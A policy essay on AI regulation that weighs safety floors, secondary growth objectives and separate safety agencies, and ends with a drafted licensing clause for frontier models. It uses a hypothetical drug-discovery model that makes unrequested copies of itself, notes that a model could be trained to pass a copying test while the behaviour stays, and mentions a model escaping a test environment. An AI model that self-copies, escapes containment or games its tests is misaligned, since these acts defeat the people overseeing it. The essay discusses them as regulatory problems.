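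Suppose the floor for the drug-discovery model is one unrequested copy in 1,000 tasks. The test results are compatible with rates on both sides of it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is lower, testers would need to run about 3,000 tasks with clearer instructions and see no copying. The biologists would wait three months for that study if the developer had to prove that the model meets the floor, but they would get the model now if the oversight body had to prove that it falls short. A floor settles the easy cases, but in this one the result depends on which side has the burden of proof.

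Floors can also become targets. Once a model reaches 0.1 per cent, officials may stop asking for improvements that would cost almost nothing, and a developer may train its model to pass the copying test without fixing the underlying behaviour. Most dangers from frontier models have no agreed unit in which to set a floor. A floor's security also depends on the procedure for changing it. If a minister can lower it by order, an industry that cannot meet it can lobby the minister to do so.

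### A secondary objective

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* ranks competitiveness and growth below the financial regulators' main objectives and requires the regulators to advance them only "so far as reasonably possible". This secondary objective is also "subject to aligning with relevant international standards", as quoted in the FCA's *Our secondary objective*. Parliament attached it to the regulators' general functions, such as making rules and setting policy, so it has less direct influence on a single company's application.

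The secondary growth objective is enforced mainly through political pressure. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* required each regulator to report to the Treasury twice on how it had complied, and the Treasury can recommend how the FCA should pursue the objective. The objective therefore came with its own reports and government backing, despite its lower rank. This pressure does not always prevail, as the PRA has still defended its capital rules.

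Research on agencies with several goals suggests why such pressure could matter more for AI. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) draws on economic models in which an agent performs several tasks for someone else and is rewarded for measured results. If progress on one task makes another harder, the agent will put more effort into the task that is easier to measure. Biber stresses that this can happen even if officials share the legislature's aims and no company has captured the agency.

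His main example is the US Forest Service, which had to protect some land from development while producing timber from the rest. Evidence suggested that as timber became more valuable, the Service opened more protected areas to logging. Congress responded with the Wilderness Act of 1964, which took away the agencies' power to create or abolish wilderness areas. A legislature could do something similar for AI by banning a few uses or capabilities outright, but it has little time for such decisions and could not vote on every new model.

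Biber's argument implies that an agency can treat safety as secondary even when its statute ranks safety first, because approvals are easier to count than prevented disasters. Ranking the goals does not change this, but better information about the neglected goal might. Biber discusses an American law that requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that could significantly affect the environment. Agencies produced about 500 of these statements a year, along with some 50,000 shorter assessments. Perhaps the law's most important effect was that agencies had to hire biologists and pollution experts, who over time could change how their colleagues thought.

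A secondary objective would improve the handling of the drug-discovery model if a restricted release were as safe as a refusal, because it would oblige the body to allow the release. The body might, for example, let 50 universities use the model on the developer's servers, with no connection from the model to outside networks. The decision is harder if the body thinks the restrictions are probably as safe as a refusal but cannot be sure. A growth report would then record what the universities gained from an approval, with no matching figure for the added risk.

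### Separate bodies

Congress separated the regulation of nuclear safety from the development of nuclear power. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission built nuclear weapons, developed civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, according to the NRC's *Governing Legislation*. Critics said the development work made it a poor safety regulator. The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the Commission, gave development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and gave licensing to the NRC. Congress also wanted both agencies to have adequate technical resources, because a safety body without experts has to rely on the industry or on the agency promoting it.

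The NRC's mandate did not need to rank safety above promotion because it had no promotional goal. Merging the NRC again with the agency that promoted nuclear power would have taken another Act, which is much harder than issuing a steer. But the ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300 partly undid the separation without a merger, by bringing the benefits of nuclear power back into the NRC's mission.

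A simpler method is to keep one agency and remove the duty to promote industry from its mandate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a duty to promote air commerce as well as make it safe. Critics blamed this combination after the crash of ValuJet Flight 592 in May 1996, as Lunken recounts in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked for a mission of "safety and only safety", a phrase that a sponsor of the change quoted in the Senate debate.

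In October 1996 the U.S. Congress passed a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate". It added safety and security, as the "highest priorities in air commerce", to the matters the FAA must consider. It also removed "promoting" from a list of aims but kept "encouraging". The FAA still had a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, although the House had wanted to remove promotion from that duty too.

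When the U.S. Congress removed only part of the FAA's duty to promote aviation, the House and Senate negotiators wrote in their conference report that they did not intend to change the agency's organisation or functions. They meant the provision to address "any public perceptions" of a conflict between promotion and safety. The FAA's later record is therefore a poor test of whether removing a promotion duty makes a regulator stricter.

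| Law | Position of safety | What happened to growth | What makes it bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport Act 2000 | Priority over the listed duties | Remains, below safety | A mandatory duty on the CAA |
| Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 | Protection is among the primary objectives | Secondary objective | A mandatory duty, with reports to the Treasury |
| FAA changes of 1996 | "Highest" priority | Promotion partly removed, encouragement kept | Matters the FAA must consider |
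| Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 | The NRC's central task | Moved to another agency | Separate organisations |

The common belief that mixed mandates cause regulatory failure is partly right. In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) used performance ratings of a broad set of US federal agencies and found that regulators with other major functions did worse at meeting their goals. But he also found that combining functions can be better than dividing them, because work toward two conflicting goals may need close coordination.

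After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so that it could concentrate on monetary policy. Critics said the Fed might set interest rates to protect banks it had supervised badly. Its defenders, including its chairman, Ben Bernanke, replied that direct contact with banks gave it information it needed to set monetary policy and lend in a crisis. Congress left supervision with the Fed and moved consumer protection into a new bureau with its own head.

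Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, managed oil development and collected the government's revenue from it. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion spilled millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, many people blamed this combination of roles, and the government split the agency into three. Carrigan thinks political and public preferences also shape an agency's priorities, so internal conflict does not explain everything. If voters and ministers want more drilling, a separate safety agency will face that pressure too.

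*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. Staff with competing missions are less certain which matters most, and this harms their work. But coordination matters more under the same conditions that make this uncertainty most harmful, so splitting the missions between agencies can still be the worse choice.

A separate safety body would probably refuse the drug-discovery model until the larger study was finished, while another agency argued publicly for the biologists. The argument would be orderly, but the safety body might never learn enough about how biologists work to think of a restricted release. The dispute would also move up to ministers, who would have the same goals as before the split and could overrule the safety body or cut its budget.

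Biber describes an arrangement between full separation and a single agency, in which one agency regulates another. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, for example, reviews other agencies' projects to make sure they do not drive endangered species to extinction. A government could likewise let a body with a growth goal license AI models but give AISI a binding say on whether a model is too dangerous. Biber expects this kind of check to protect a neglected goal better than advice would, but also to cause more litigation and delay.

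### Can one more duty make a difference?

Carr objects more generally to writing new duties, because Carr thinks complicated systems usually improve when people take things away. Regulators already have obligations under their founding statutes and under laws on data protection, human rights, the environment and other matters. If a regulator with hundreds of duties can already justify almost any decision, a new safety clause might only give it one more duty to choose from.

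A regulator's freedom comes from having unranked duties as well as many of them. A regulator with 400 equal duties has 79,800 pairs that could conflict (400 × 399 ÷ 2), and it decides each conflict itself. Ranking safety above the rest would settle in advance every conflict that involves safety, though these account for only 399 of the pairs, or 0.5 per cent. For a new AI body with three duties, the same ranking would settle two of the three pairs. Ranking therefore matters most when there are few duties, which supports Carr's case for removing some.

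HM Treasury's *Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy Regulatory Environment* (2026) describes how financial regulators have to consider and document a long list of principles one by one whenever they exercise certain functions. The government plans to require this only when they write a long-term strategy, at least once every five years. Of those who answered the consultation question, 38 per cent supported the change, 35 per cent broadly supported it with some concerns, and 26 per cent opposed it.

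An AI law could borrow the idea by having the body consider growth when it writes its strategy, but not when it decides a particular developer's case. This would protect individual decisions from commercial pressure, but there is a risk that a strategy written in a bad year for the economy would influence every decision for the next five years.

Carr's proposed remedy, a Regulators Bill, could have weakened a safety priority because it would have given ministers wide powers to add, amend or remove regulators' duties without a new Act. A minister could have used these powers to remove 300 obsolete duties, but also to remove the duty that put safety first. Parliament could avoid this by excluding the safety duty from any such power.

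### An illustrative clause

The clause below combines a floor with strict priority and keeps a limited role for growth. It is written for an invented British body, the Authority, which can refuse frontier models.

> (1) A developer must not supply a frontier model to others unless the Authority's approval is in force. (2) The Authority must refuse or withdraw approval unless the developer shows that the model, with its safeguards, meets the safety standard. (3) The Secretary of State must set the safety standard by regulations, after publishing the Authority's advice. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before they take effect. (4) If a model meets the standard, the Authority must approve it. The Authority may attach conditions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove. If two sets of conditions protect the public equally well, it must choose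 the set that preserves more of the model's benefits. (5) Subsection (2) has priority over every other duty of the Authority. Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 does not apply to decisions under this section. (6) Ministers may publish guidance on the Authority's general strategy. They must not direct or advise it on a particular model or developer, or on the evidence it should accept. (7) The Authority must publish its reasons for every approval, refusal and withdrawal, with its estimates of the harm risked and the benefits lost. It may withhold details that would help someone cause harm. (8) The Authority must decide within four months of receiving a complete application. It may pause this period once, for up to three months, to obtain further evidence. If it misses the deadline, the model remains unapproved, the Authority must explain the delay to Parliament within 14 days, and the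 developer may ask a tribunal to order a decision.

Subsection (2) requires the Authority to refuse any model that falls short of the standard, so the Authority does not have to balance safety against growth. It also cannot quietly lower the standard, as a regulator with a duty to maintain "a high standard" might. Elected politicians decide how much risk the country accepts, which answers the reformers' complaint that ministers leave this decision to regulators. But they make it in public and for all developers at once.

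Writing the standard would be difficult. It would probably consist of tests with pass marks for measurable dangers and a safety case for the rest. Parliament could also fall behind the technology, so a fuller law might let the Authority tighten the standard immediately, subject to a later vote, but require a vote before the standard is relaxed.

The developer bears the burden of proving that the model is safe enough, because it knows the model best and can pay for the tests. In the hypothetical case, the developer would either run the 3,000 tasks or find a version that did not need them. The words "with its safeguards" allow the second option. If the developer could show that the model had no route to outside networks, the 50 universities might start work at once, while everyone else would wait for the study.

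Subsection (4) obliges the Authority to approve a model that meets the standard, so it cannot keep inventing objections. The gross disproportion test, from British safety law, still lets the Authority ask for inexpensive improvements beyond that standard. The Authority counts effects on growth as part of a condition's cost and uses them to choose between equally safe conditions.

**Steers.** Without the second sentence of subsection (5), ministers could extend the growth duty to the Authority by order. The Transport Act has a similar provision that stops the CAA's older general objectives from applying to its air traffic functions. Subsection (6) stops a minister from pressing for one company's model, but ministers could still get much the same result by replacing the Authority's head, as they did at the CMA. Fixed terms and limited grounds for dismissal would help, though no wording can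 stop officials from guessing what a minister wants.

**Reasons.** The Authority has to explain approvals as well as refusals, so that approving does not take less paperwork than refusing. Publishing both estimates also puts a figure on whichever goal is neglected, in line with Biber's argument.

The four-month deadline matches the new limit the Treasury plans for complete applications from new financial firms. The Treasury found almost no opposition to shorter deadlines, although one respondent feared they would put speed before thoroughness. Lord Lilley told the House of Lords that financial regulators get round their time limits by restarting the clock whenever they ask for new information, so the clause allows only one pause.

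Treating silence as refusal fits the burden of proof. If silence meant approval, a developer could gain by answering questions slowly, and an understaffed Authority might allow the release of a dangerous model without anyone having decided to. The Authority can still approve a safe model late, but nobody can recall published weights. An Authority afraid of blame might refuse models by doing nothing, so it must answer to Parliament and a tribunal. Approval by default would be more reasonable for small updates to an approved model, where the likely harm is lower and the Authority could otherwise receive more applications than it can review.

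### The clause beside current proposals

Few current proposals rank safety this clearly. The draft American bill on CAISI would list national leadership alongside measuring risk, and Britain's planned growth bill would give ministers more power to steer regulators. The most ambitious recent plan is from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law for frontier developers with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

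Amodei's plan would let the government act earlier than the illustrative clause would. A model can be dangerous before its release, as an OpenAI model's escape from a test environment showed, and a law that covers only supply to others would not have prevented that escape. The disadvantage is that officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist, using forecasts of what it might be able to do. A power to block training also doesn't settle who bears the burden of proof. If training may begin unless the government objects, the government has to find the danger first, whereas a licence for training would require the developer to show first that it is safe.

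The proposed compulsory wait would guarantee officials a minimum of 90 days, whereas a decision deadline limits how long they can take. Evaluators would get time that they now lack because companies are competing with each other, although 90 days would be of little use without enough evaluators.

Speed is a problem for any such law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts the slowness of political institutions with the pace of AI, whose models went in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A safety standard that needs a vote in both Houses is open to this criticism, particularly if the first version contains a mistake.

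Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Capture means that companies turn regulation to their own advantage, for example through requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford. The charge deserves an answer because Amodei runs one of the companies the law would cover, and the heads of several others had backed his call for a slowdown in September. Risk assessments and resident evaluators also cost a small company proportionately more than a large one.

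The details of the plan fit the charge less well. It targets frontier developers, few of which are small, and the wait would set back the leading company most, since others could use the time to catch up. The plan would also give the government a power that could stop Anthropic's own training runs. Capture could still happen later, because the government will need people to write the tests, and most people with the expertise work for the developers. The illustrative clause has the same weakness. Publishing the Authority's advice and reasons would let competitors and outside researchers look for tests that favour one company, but the government would also have to pay enough to employ experts who do not depend on the industry.
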